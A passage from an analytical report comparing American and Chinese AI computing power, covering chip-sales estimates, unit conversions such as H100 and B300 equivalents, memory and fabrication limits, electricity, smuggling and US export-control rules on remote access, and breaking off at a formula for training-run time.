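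That is a ratio of about 10 to 1, with an 80 per cent interval from 6 to 18. In the same report, the United States leads by about 11 to 1 if all compute is counted by where it is located, and by about 8.1 to 1 if it is counted by who uses it. The top five American developers lead by only 6.2 to 1 if the unit is memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can fetch data from their memory.

Pilz and Khan argue for tighter export controls on chips, and a wide gap in compute helps their case because it makes chips look like the advantage most worth protecting. That is a good reason to look at how such figures are produced, though not to dismiss them. Analysts estimate how many chips of each type chipmakers have sold, convert them to a common unit, subtract those not in use, and assign the rest to countries and developers.

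### From chip sales to a stock of compute

No public register lists the world's AI chips, so most counts start from sales. Epoch AI launched a database of AI chip sales in January 2026. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the database covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei and relies on financial reports and analysts' estimates, because makers often don't disclose exact sales numbers.

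The quality of the estimates varies by maker and is weakest for Huawei, the largest Chinese maker covered. For the third quarter of 2024, Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts sales of Nvidia's H100 and H200 at 791,000, with a range from 676,000 to 930,000. Epoch has no model for estimating Huawei's unit sales from revenue. It enters exactly 100,000 Ascend 910B chips for each of the first three quarters of 2024, and cautions in a database note against taking the ranges too literally.

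The analyst then converts the chip counts into an equivalent number of reference chips. This means multiplying the number of chips of each type by the speed of that type, adding up the results and dividing by the speed of the reference chip. Epoch AI uses the same kind of calculation to work out how much performance buyers get per dollar. Its sales database uses Nvidia's older H100 as the reference, so dividing the compute figure for a type of chip by the number of units shows how many H100s each chip is equivalent to.

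| Chip | Maker | H100 equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 |
| H20 | Nvidia | 0.15 |
| H100 or H200 | Nvidia | 1.00 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 0.35 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 |
| TPU v5e | Google | 0.20 |
| TPU v6e | Google | 0.93 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 |
| MI300X | AMD | 1.32 |

These weights can reverse a comparison. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market and slowed its arithmetic to comply with American export rules. Epoch estimates that in the first three quarters of 2024, Nvidia sold about 637,000 H20s and Huawei sold about 338,000 Ascend chips, but that the H20s were equivalent to only 95,000 H100s and the Ascend chips to 135,000.

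Growth figures also depend on whether chips or compute are counted. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65 per cent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but twice as much compute, because the newer chips are faster. Third-quarter shipments came to two million H100 equivalents. This is roughly 800,000 B300 equivalents, since a B300-generation chip does about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. Pilz and Khan project that the top five Chinese developers together will have about 650,000 B300 equivalents at the end of 2026.

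A sales total still overstates the number of chips in use, because some have broken down, some have been replaced and others are waiting for a building or a power connection. Retirement has little effect on the world total because the stock is growing so fast. Epoch estimates that it has grown 3.3-fold each year since 2022, and at that rate chips more than three years old make up under 3 per cent of it. In a country whose stock only doubled each year, they would make up 12.5 per cent, so ignoring retirement overstates a slower-growing country's computing power relative to a faster-growing one's.

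The delay between sale and first use has a larger effect. When compute grows 3.3 times a year and the average delay is three months, about a quarter of the compute sold so far is not yet running. If data centres in one country wait longer for electricity than those in another, comparing sales will exaggerate the first country's usable compute relative to the second's. Epoch's more recent figures show somewhat slower growth, with the compute sold each quarter rising about 2.5 times a year since 2024, which slightly reduces the effect of a delay.

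### Which country, and which developer?

Sales figures show how many chips a maker sold but seldom where they ended up. In October 2026, Epoch released a second database that traces chips through customs records. The method works because most of the trade starts in Taiwan, where companies package nearly all advanced AI chips (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). Epoch adds an estimate of the chips China makes for itself.

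By this count, 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. China has about 18 per cent of the chips by number, so its average chip is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere. 何 attributes this to export controls and China's reliance on weaker chips. Comparing chip numbers instead of compute makes China look almost twice as strong.

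The American share of new compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. That helps explain why Pilz and Khan's ratio by location, projected to the end of the year, is higher than Epoch's 7.2, which includes several years when the American share was smaller.

Customs records cannot show who uses a chip. Chinese companies rent compute in other countries, which is why the ratio of American to Chinese compute falls from 11 by location to 8.1 by user. How much they rent can be roughly estimated from the two ratios. If American users have exactly as much compute as the United States contains, a ratio of 8.1 means that Chinese users have about 36 per cent more than China contains, with the extra compute all rented abroad. If they rent it inside the United States, the figure is 32 per cent, because each rented chip also reduces the American total. The true figure could be higher, since American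 companies also use data centres abroad.

Compute rented abroad can train a model as well as compute at home, but it is less secure because a foreign government can restrict access to it, as the newest U.S. licensing rules are meant to do.

Dividing a country's computing power among its developers is even harder. Pilz and Khan give figures for individual developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Seed, ByteDance's model-building lab. ByteDance also needs chips to run TikTok, so outsiders have to guess how many are available to Seed.

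Published models offer little help with this guess. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. For more than 40 per cent of them, they found no public indication of which chips the developer used for training.

One rough check is to compare the developers' total with the world's. The top five American developers would together have about 6.9 million B300 equivalents, or 17 million H100 equivalents, at the end of 2026. The whole world had just over 15 million H100 equivalents in January. If the world's stock grew 3.3 times during the year, the five would have about a third of it, which is compatible with Epoch's finding that frontier laboratories use less than half of the world's AI compute. Slower growth would give the five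 a larger share, and much slower growth would make Pilz and Khan's American figure look too high.

### Why the unit changes the answer

Converting every chip to B300 equivalents accounts only for processing speed. A chip's performance in practice also depends on how precise the numbers must be, how quickly it can access its memory, how well it exchanges data with neighbouring chips and how good the software is.

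AI chips can store a number in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Using fewer bits makes the arithmetic faster but less precise, so developers use as few as they can without degrading the model too much. According to Nvidia's specifications, a B300 performs about five quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, against two quadrillion for an H100. The B300 also performs about 15 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, while the H100 has no hardware for this 4-bit arithmetic and must use 8 bits instead. One B300 therefore does the work of 2.5 H100s for a developer who needs 8 bits, and of about 7.5 for one who can use 4.

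It is unclear how many developers can manage with 4-bit precision. In an earlier analysis of chip exports, the Institute for Progress expected some to use the low-precision features of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B300) during 2026, but saw no evidence that any had yet done so at scale. American developers have most of these chips, so counting in 4-bit operations would widen their measured lead.

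When a chip runs a model, memory speed can matter more than processing speed. A model with 50 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up 50 gigabytes. To write one token for one user, the chip has to read all of it from memory and do about 100 billion operations. An H100 can read 3.35 terabytes a second, enough for 67 tokens a second, while its arithmetic units could handle about 20,000, so most of its processing speed goes unused. The H20, which Nvidia weakened for China, has only 15 per cent of the H100's processing speed, but it is faster at this job because it can read four terabytes a second, enough for 80 tokens.

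The H20's advantage shrinks when it serves many users at once, because each reading of the model then produces a token for every user, and arithmetic speed becomes the limit. Training also needs far more arithmetic for each byte read. A count that gives each H20 a single weight therefore can't reflect that the chip is poor for training but good for some kinds of inference.

This is probably a large part of why the top-five ratio drops from 10 to 6.2 when Pilz and Khan measure bandwidth. The drop implies that, for the same processing speed, the Chinese developers have about 1.7 times as much memory bandwidth as the American ones. Nvidia sold roughly 960,000 H20s in 2024, by Epoch's estimate. The H200 has a similar but smaller effect, because its memory is over 40 per cent faster than the H100's while its arithmetic is no faster.

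Links between chips matter because a large model does not fit on one chip. The chips that share it must constantly exchange results, and slow links leave them waiting. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), an essay from the venture capital firm Wing, reports a SemiAnalysis test in which Blackwell B200 chips ran a DeepSeek model. Each chip produced 941 tokens a second in a standard eight-chip server and 4,130 in a rack that links 72 of them.

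Software can matter even more. Wing also describes an AMD chip that served one of Alibaba's Qwen models at 192 tokens a second in February 2026 and 3,660 in May. The hardware was the same, but programmers had made three changes to the open-source program that ran the model. Gains this large are unlikely to be common, because the February software must have been very poor, but they show how far a chip's real output can fall below its specification. The software for Huawei's chips is newer than the software for Nvidia's, so counting Huawei's chips in B300 equivalents may overstate how much computing Chinese developers get from them.

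Well-tuned training runs typically achieve 35 to 50 per cent of their chips' theoretical speed, and poorly tuned ones as little as 10 to 20 per cent. If American developers averaged 40 per cent and Chinese developers 30, a 10 to 1 American lead in theoretical computing power would become about 13 to 1 in useful work. Developers rarely publish these percentages, so outsiders can't make this correction with confidence.

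### Epoch's inference index

Epoch has tried to combine several of these factors into one number. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces an Inference Performance Index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as processing speed. The index rates chips on agentic work and expresses the result as an equivalent number of GB300s, the version of the B300 that Nvidia pairs with its own central processors.

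The index gives very different results from a count of operations. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that the index rates a GB300 at about 25 H100s, although a GB300 does only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations. Linking the chips in groups of 72 instead of eight accounts for a factor of about 1.9 in this tenfold gap. The remaining factor of about five presumably comes from larger and faster memory and from lower precision. Old chips handle agentic work poorly because the model must keep a long record of its task in memory, and a chip with little memory can hold only a few such records at a time.

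The index would probably make the American lead look larger, even though bandwidth alone makes it look smaller. If one country had 100 GB300s and another had 25 H100s, the first would lead by 10 to 1 in 8-bit operations and by 100 to 1 on the index. The real difference between the two measures would be much smaller, because American companies still run many old chips and Chinese companies rent new ones abroad.

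Growth rates also depend on the measure used. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports that 8-bit compute grew 2.6× over the same period. A country that bought few of the newest chips that year fell further behind in its capacity to run agents than in processing speed.

The Institute for Progress reached much smaller ratios when it compared Blackwell chips with the H200. It estimated that Blackwell had almost no advantage on many inference tasks, an advantage of 1.5 times in training, and one of up to five times on the inference tasks that suit it best. The figures of 5 and 25 come from different comparisons, since the H200 has considerably more memory than the H100. The institute also concluded that Chinese laboratories with older chips could match American training machines at 50 per cent higher cost, so its training ratio seems to be per dollar, while Epoch's is per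 chip.

Even a perfect index would need to set a target for how fast each user receives tokens. Nexithon Technologies describes a November 2026 test of Nvidia's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72. With 1,536 requests at once, the rack produced 48,929 tokens a second, but each user got only 32 tokens a second and some waited more than nine seconds for the first. With five requests, it produced 804 tokens a second and each user got 161. Total output differed by a factor of 61 on the same type of machine, so a country's daily token capacity means little unless the speed for each user is also given.

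Equipment other than chips also affects output. In another test, the data storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius ran a DeepSeek model on eight B300s for long programming sessions. Output per chip rose 3.7 times when they added shared storage for what the model had already processed, so that it did not have to repeat the work. WEKA has an interest in the result, but the mechanism is simple, and the gain would not appear in a count of accelerators.

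### How the published ratios compare

Two other writers put the American advantage over China close to Pilz and Khan's ratio by user. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, uses 9 to 1. Dan Wang's essay *America and China*, published in Freedom Frequency by the Hoover Institution in November 2026, uses roughly 7 to 1. The writers may have drawn on some of the same data, in which case their agreement is weak confirmation.

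Counting production gives a far larger ratio. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the United States will produce about 6.89 million B300 equivalents in 2026 and Huawei will produce between 62,000 and 160,000. The US figure must refer to chips that American companies design, since most of them pass through Taiwan.

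| Source | What it compares | US lead over China |
|---|---|---|
| Pilz and Khan | Top five developers, by processing speed | 10 to 1 |
| Pilz and Khan | Top five developers, by memory bandwidth | 6.2 to 1 |
| Pilz and Khan | Compute located in each country | 11 to 1 |
| Pilz and Khan | Compute used by each country | 8.1 to 1 |
| Epoch AI | Compute acquired since 2022 | 7.2 to 1 |
| Parrack | National compute | 9 to 1 |
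| Parrack | One leading laboratory in each country | 3.5 to 1 |
| Freedom Frequency | National compute | 7 to 1 |
| Institute for Progress, cited by Feith | Chips produced in 2026, with Huawei as the only Chinese maker | 43 to 1 up to 111 to 1 |

The production ratio is a poor guide to what Chinese developers can do now, because they still rely mainly on non-Huawei chips. It would be a better guide to their position if they stopped importing chips and renting them abroad, though it leaves out Huawei's Chinese competitors.

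Parrack's ratio for single laboratories is harder to reconcile with the rest because it is a third of Pilz and Khan's ratio for the top five. Both could be right if one Chinese developer has most of the compute. For example, if one of the top five Chinese developers had 400,000 of their combined 650,000 B300 equivalents, an average American developer would have only 3.4 times as much as that developer. Otherwise, the two sources' factual claims conflict. The difference matters because a single well-supplied laboratory is enough to produce a frontier model.

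Parrack also has a position to defend, since the essay argues that the United States has room to slow its frontier research for the sake of safety. That argument is easier to accept if the American lead in compute is large.

Nvidia has the opposite incentive, because it wants to sell chips to China and can argue that controls are pointless if China has nearly caught up. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, an Epoch article by Blablová and Rahman, quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that "China is right behind us." His remark gives no ratio, so it can't be checked in the same way. Blablová and Rahman agree that Chinese hardware has been gaining in both processing speed and data transfer, but they reject Huang's conclusion, partly because Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia's chips.

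Chinese executives have not quantified the gap either, but their comments fit the American estimates better than Huang's. Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described limited access to compute. A company that wants customers and investors has little reason to invent a shortage, though executives may complain of one to explain slow progress or win state support.

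### Chips that are easy to miscount

The largest known uncertainty in China's chip supply for 2026 is how many of the H200s warehoused in Hong Kong will enter the mainland. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 were waiting there in November. Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, though it had let some H200s in, and several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

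At 2.5 to one, the waiting chips equal about 240,000 B300 equivalents, more than the high estimate of Huawei's output for the year. If they all went to the top five Chinese developers and were not already in Pilz and Khan's projection, the ratio would fall from about 10.5 to 7.7. The waiting chips would appear in a count of shipments that treats Hong Kong as part of China, but not in a count of running chips.

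Smuggling also makes the count less certain. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At Epoch's price of $25,000 per H100, the $3.2 billion difference would buy at most 128,000 H100s, equivalent to about 50,000 B300s.

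SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a much higher figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China. If these were H100s drawing 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling, there would be about 1.1 million of them, equivalent to roughly 430,000 B300s. The two estimates don't contradict each other, because the first covers one route over two years and the second covers all routes and years. But the second amounts to two-thirds of the compute that Pilz and Khan assign to the top five Chinese developers combined, and anyone estimating China's compute has to choose a figure between the two.

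Another method is to count the machines themselves instead of sales. Epoch AI compiles a dataset of individual supercomputers, or clusters, from public sources. In March 2025 Epoch estimated that the dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total. The United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the dataset and China about 15 per cent. Because coverage is so low, these shares depend heavily on which owners disclose their machines. The dataset is more useful for tracking the largest sites, which are hard to hide.

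Those sites matter because a training run needs many chips that work closely together, and a national total does not show whether they do. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argued that China had enough chips to match the largest American training runs, which then used about 100,000 chips, despite its smaller total. The comparison has since become less favourable to China. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. On Pilz and Khan's figures, the top five Chinese developers together have less than half the compute of the average top-five American developer. Even if they pooled all of it, they could match an American training run only if that run used less than half of its developer's chips.

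Pilz and Khan's interval of 6 to 18 allows for some of this uncertainty. They see about a one in five chance that the true ratio lies outside it, and each end is a factor of about 1.7 from the central estimate. Measuring memory bandwidth instead of processing speed lowers the ratio to 6.2, almost the bottom of the interval, with no change in the estimate of who has which chips. Even at the bottom of the interval, the American developers would have six times as much compute as the Chinese ones.

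## Can a country keep and enlarge its computing power?

If the world's stock of AI compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, today's chips will make up only about 30 per cent of it a year from now, and nearly all of the rest will be chips that factories have not yet made. A country can therefore keep a lead of six or ten to one only while it can get new chips and power them.

No country does this alone. American developers depend on foreign factories too, but Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands let their companies supply them.

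| Link in the chain | What to measure | Who is strongest | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Operations per second per chip | United States (Nvidia, Google, AMD) | Huawei, ahead of several smaller designers |
| Fabrication | Transistors per square millimetre; share of chips that work | Taiwan (TSMC), using Dutch machines from ASML | SMIC, which cannot buy the most advanced machines |
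| High-bandwidth memory | Gigabytes produced per year | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung), then the United States (Micron) | CXMT and XMC, which are just starting volume production |
| Data-centre construction | Megawatts completed per year; months to build | United States | Much lower spending |
| Electricity | Total generation; megawatts available at a site | China | More than twice American generation |

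### Speed per chip and number of chips

Huawei is the most useful single gauge of Chinese supply because of its large share of the AI compute that China makes for itself. Epoch AI assumed that share was about 80 per cent in a study of Huawei's plans to 2031, published in September 2026. Huawei's main chip this year, the Ascend 950, performs one quadrillion 8-bit operations a second. That is half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, and a fifth the speed of Nvidia's B300. In 4-bit arithmetic, the B300 is almost seven times as fast as the Ascend 950.

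The gap is smaller in memory speed. The 950DT, the version of the chip with better memory, reads four terabytes a second, half as much as the B300. Epoch assumes it will also cost about half as much, so the two would offer about the same memory speed per dollar. A company that mostly runs models would therefore lose less by buying Huawei's chips than one that trains models.

Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Adjusted for speed, Huawei's chips would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, a roughly 25-fold gap in total computing power. Even at the end of Epoch's range most favourable to Huawei, the company would produce only 6 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

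Estimates of Huawei's production have varied widely. Epoch's figure equals about 350,000 B300 equivalents, more than twice the Institute for Progress's high estimate for the same year. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from December 2025, treated 800,000 chips in 2025 as an aggressive assumption, and Epoch now believes Huawei made about that many. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants to keep export controls, so a low estimate of Chinese output suited the argument. But the same aggressive scenario assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026 and still produce only about 4 per cent of Nvidia's compute. Nvidia's chips are so much faster that errors of this size in the number of chips hardly affect the conclusion that Huawei is far behind.

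### Fabrication

A chip's speed depends largely on how many transistors fit on each piece of silicon, called a die. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. American and allied export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, out of China. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its twofold advantage until at least 2030.

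Huawei can compensate with larger dies, but a larger share of them will have defects. If defects fall at random, the share of dies with no defects is e^(−*DA*), where *D* is the number of defects per unit of area and *A* is the area of the die. In Epoch's example, 70 per cent of phone chips with an area of 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect rate, only 12 per cent of dies of 800 square millimetres would work.

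This probably explains why Huawei moved to smaller dies. Its 910C, the leading chip of 2025, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. At the defect rate in Epoch's example, the smaller size would raise the share of working dies from 18 to 35 per cent. The trade-off is that the 950 is slower than the 910C at the arithmetic most used in training.

The 910C also relied partly on chips made in Taiwan. McGuire reports that TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, despite the controls, and Epoch says that Huawei obtained wafers by ordering through another company. Huawei's 2025 chip sales therefore partly reflect Taiwan's fabrication capacity as well as China's.

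Huawei's long-term plan is to stack two layers of logic, a design it calls LogicFolding. It plans to try this in phones first and bring it to the Ascend line in 2030. Nvidia expects to ship a stacked chip with denser layers in 2028. Orders for the bonding machines that stacking requires give an early sign of whether Huawei is on course. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of these machines, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. Besi's customers also use the machines for other products, so the orders are only suggestive.

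### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor so that it can read them quickly. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million foreign stacks before American controls took effect. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's production this year depends on its share of that stockpile, which the company is expected to use up in 2026.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Type of memory | Probable source |
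|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, ordinary memory | China |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | HBM | Foreign stockpile and smuggling in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM | China |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM | Smuggling in 2026 |

About a third of these chips use foreign memory, but that third supplies about 40 per cent of the compute because it includes the 910C, the fastest of the three models. Epoch infers the amount of smuggling from jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls this part of its estimate highly speculative.

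According to Epoch, Huawei's output could stay near 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 without foreign memory. That figure excludes chips with ordinary memory, which make up half of this year's units. If they are included, Chinese memory supports about 500,000 H100 equivalents in 2026, or 2 per cent of Nvidia's output. Epoch excludes them because Huawei's published plans up to 2029 contain no further chips of this kind, though it accepts that a severe shortage could change those plans.

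Nvidia's lead over Huawei in total compute depends on how much more usable HBM it gets and how much more compute it attaches to each gigabyte. If Huawei relied on Chinese HBM alone in 2026, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable HBM and 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte, and so nearly 200 times as much compute overall. In 2028 the two ratios would be 11 and 9, and Nvidia would have about 100 times as much compute. Chinese memory makers are thus on course to remove much of the shortage by 2028, when the slowness of Huawei's chips will matter almost as much as the remaining shortage. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents, at most 18 per cent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

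### The case that China is close behind

Since saying that China was "right behind us", Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, has also pointed to lost sales. In the Associated Press story *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), he said that Nvidia had held about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before export controls, and he called its Chinese competitors "giants". But Washington blocked Nvidia's sales and Beijing then encouraged companies to buy domestic chips, so Nvidia's market share would have fallen even if Huawei's chips had not improved.

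The chips themselves provided better evidence for Huang's view. Blablová and Rahman found that, in 16-bit arithmetic, the best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018 but only three times as fast in 2025. Chinese memory speeds were also growing faster, by 24 per cent a year compared with 13 per cent for Western chips. But the Chinese chip in the 2025 comparison was Huawei's 910C, which had Taiwanese dies and Korean memory. The gap widened again when Huawei had to rely more on Chinese suppliers.

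In September 2026 Huawei moved up the release of two AI chips. *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (Cooter, 2026) reports that the Ascend 960DT will arrive in the first quarter of 2027, nine months early, and a sister chip in the third quarter, three months early. The 4-bit speed of the 960PR will be double what was expected, according to *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

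This weakens Epoch's forecast that Nvidia's lead in speed per chip would grow to about 17.5 to 1 in 2027. The full study used the older schedule and compared Rubin, at about 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, with Huawei's 950, at two quadrillion. Huawei had planned to double the 950's speed to four quadrillion in the 960. If the 960PR doubles it again, to eight quadrillion, Rubin's lead over it will be about 4.4 to 1.

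Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, summarised Epoch's study a week after the announcement and took the new plans into account. They put Huawei's planned gain over two generations of chips at sevenfold, up from fourfold in the full study, but still expect Huawei to remain around four years behind Nvidia until 2030. Part of the gain comes from designing the chip for low-precision arithmetic, which helps only with work that tolerates it. And if memory limits the number of chips, doubling the speed of each one can at most double total output, for example from 1 to 2 per cent of Nvidia's. Huawei also admits that it cannot keep up with demand, as Peddie (2026) notes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*.

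Huawei is most competitive when it links many chips into one machine. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 of its 910C chips. By Blablová and Rahman's figures, it does about 1.8 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as a rack of 72 Nvidia B200s, but uses more than five times as many chips, which together draw 3.7 times as much power. Huawei says customers have installed more than 1,000 such machines (TechNode, *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode*, 2026). If each has 384 chips, they contain at least 384,000 in total, which is plausible given Epoch's estimate that 800,000 were made in 2025.

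Huawei's next system will link 8,192 chips, too many for every pair to have a full-speed connection. Huawei has not published figures showing how much this slows real work. Its software is another weakness. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. As more Chinese laboratories use Ascend chips, they will find and report faults, so the software weakness could shrink faster than the others.

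### Building the data centres

A data centre's size is usually measured by its power in megawatts, which is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the power each one draws, including servers and cooling. According to McGuire, the largest in operation at the end of 2025 was Colossus in Memphis, with the equivalent of about 275,000 H200 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, that many H200s would need about 385 megawatts. Its successor, Colossus 2, is larger and has about 14 times the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger.

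Comparing sites by megawatts overstates the computing power of Chinese sites that use Chinese chips. Nvidia's B200 does about twice as much 16-bit arithmetic per watt as Huawei's 910C, so a 100-megawatt site full of 910Cs can do about as much of this arithmetic as a 50-megawatt site full of B200s.

The time from groundbreaking to operation matters because compute grows so quickly. If a site takes two years to build instead of one, it opens when the world has 3.3 times as much compute as it had a year earlier, so its share of the total is smaller. Published construction times are hard to compare. For example, xAI said it had the first 100,000 chips at Colossus running within 122 days in 2024, but it used an existing factory building. A fair comparison needs the same starting point, such as an empty plot, and the same finish, such as the first hall in operation.

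Spending is a rougher measure of how much each country is building. McGuire reported in December 2025 that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and that the bank Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine by 2027. McGuire attributes the gap to Chinese companies being unable to get enough chips to fill more buildings. If so, the gap reflects the chip shortage and is a poor measure of how fast China could build.

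### When electricity is the limit

China generates an average of more than 1,100 gigawatts of electricity, and the United States about 500. Even McGuire, who thinks the United States leads in AI because of its chips, accepts that China equals or surpasses it in electricity generation.

Whether that helps depends on how many chips need power. Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 would need about two gigawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each, less than 0.2 per cent of China's electricity generation. If Nvidia sold China three million H200s in a year, a scenario McGuire considered, they would need only about four gigawatts more. So for the next few years, China will run out of chips long before it runs out of electricity, although individual sites may still lack a grid connection.

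The United States is closer to the limit. A B300 draws about two kilowatts, including its server and cooling. If American data centres get 78 per cent of Nvidia's 5.9 million chips, matching the American share of new compute in early 2026, those chips will need about nine gigawatts. This would add demand equal to nearly 2 per cent of the country's average electricity output in one year, not counting Google's and Amazon's chips. The shortage is mostly local. A developer needs hundreds of megawatts at one site. The utility may have to build new lines and substations there, and residents worried about their bills, water or air may oppose the project. Some developers avoid the wait by burning gas on site.

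Power limits a country's computing when companies have chips they cannot plug in, but if powered buildings stand empty, the shortage is of chips. National electricity generation is therefore a poor indicator of next year's compute, and the megawatts that utilities will connect by a given date are a better one. Delays in getting power would have to be extreme to cancel the American advantage in chips. If half of Nvidia's 2026 output sat idle for lack of power, the other half would still be about 13 times Huawei's output.

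China's electricity surplus could matter more in the 2030s. Power stations and transmission lines last for decades, so those China has already built will still be running then. Chinese companies could use the surplus to make up for inefficient chips by running more of them, if SMIC and the memory makers could supply enough.

### Rented compute can be withdrawn

Chinese developers have got around part of the chip shortage by renting computing power abroad. Croucher (2026), in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*, describes one supplier, the Singapore company Megaspeed, which rents Nvidia-powered computing to Chinese customers. American law long allowed this because the US Commerce Department decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote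 Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. From 2023, however, shipping the same chip to a Chinese-owned company abroad required a licence, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

The department narrowed the exception for renting on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that will supply a significant volume of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It also requires a licence for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company. The department sees a high risk that chips sent to these five countries will be diverted.

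The threshold is low by the standards of frontier training. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at 12 million units of total processing performance. This legal measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several linked data centres, because the rule counts them together. The rule also covers chips that an operator bought for other customers and later switches to Chinese customers.

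The rule also applies to existing contracts. Data centres that already supplied this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that don't may face restrictions on future chip purchases. Because the operators need American technology to expand, the United States can impose this rule on data centres abroad that it does not own.

If Chinese users lost all the computing power they rent abroad, Pilz and Khan's ratio by user would rise from 8.1 to 1 to about 11 to 1. The actual loss will probably be smaller, because officials will judge applications case by case and the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users. A company could claim the exemption and use some of the same chips to train models, and outsiders would struggle to detect this.

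In January 2026, however, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened American controls by replacing a presumption that the bureau would refuse sales of H200s to China with case-by-case review. Chips bought under that policy would stay in China even if the United States reversed it, whereas a provider abroad can cut off access to rented chips. An estimate of China's compute access therefore needs a date and a separate figure for rented compute. That figure will remain uncertain at least until the first licensing decisions under the November rule.

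## What does the speed of a training cycle reveal?

A developer that loses chips can still train a model, but it has to wait longer for the result. How quickly a country's companies produce new models could therefore help check estimates of their computing power. But people use "speed" for three different lengths of time.

A training run is one continuous process of fitting a model to data. The training cycle is the whole path from the first experiments for a model to its release, and the release interval is the time between two major releases by the same developer. The training cycle for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was months longer than its final training run. Epoch AI estimates that the run lasted 90 to 165 days, probably between May and September 2024. OpenAI released the model in February 2025, about five months after the run ended, and it had also done smaller "derisking" runs before the final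 one.

The time between releases can be much shorter than a training cycle, because developers work on several models at once. If a cycle takes 12 months and a developer starts a new one every three months, it will eventually release a model every three months. A developer that halves the time between releases may have shortened its cycle, or it may be running twice as many cycles at once.

### From chips to days

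The length of a single run follows from four numbers:

run time = total FLOP / (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

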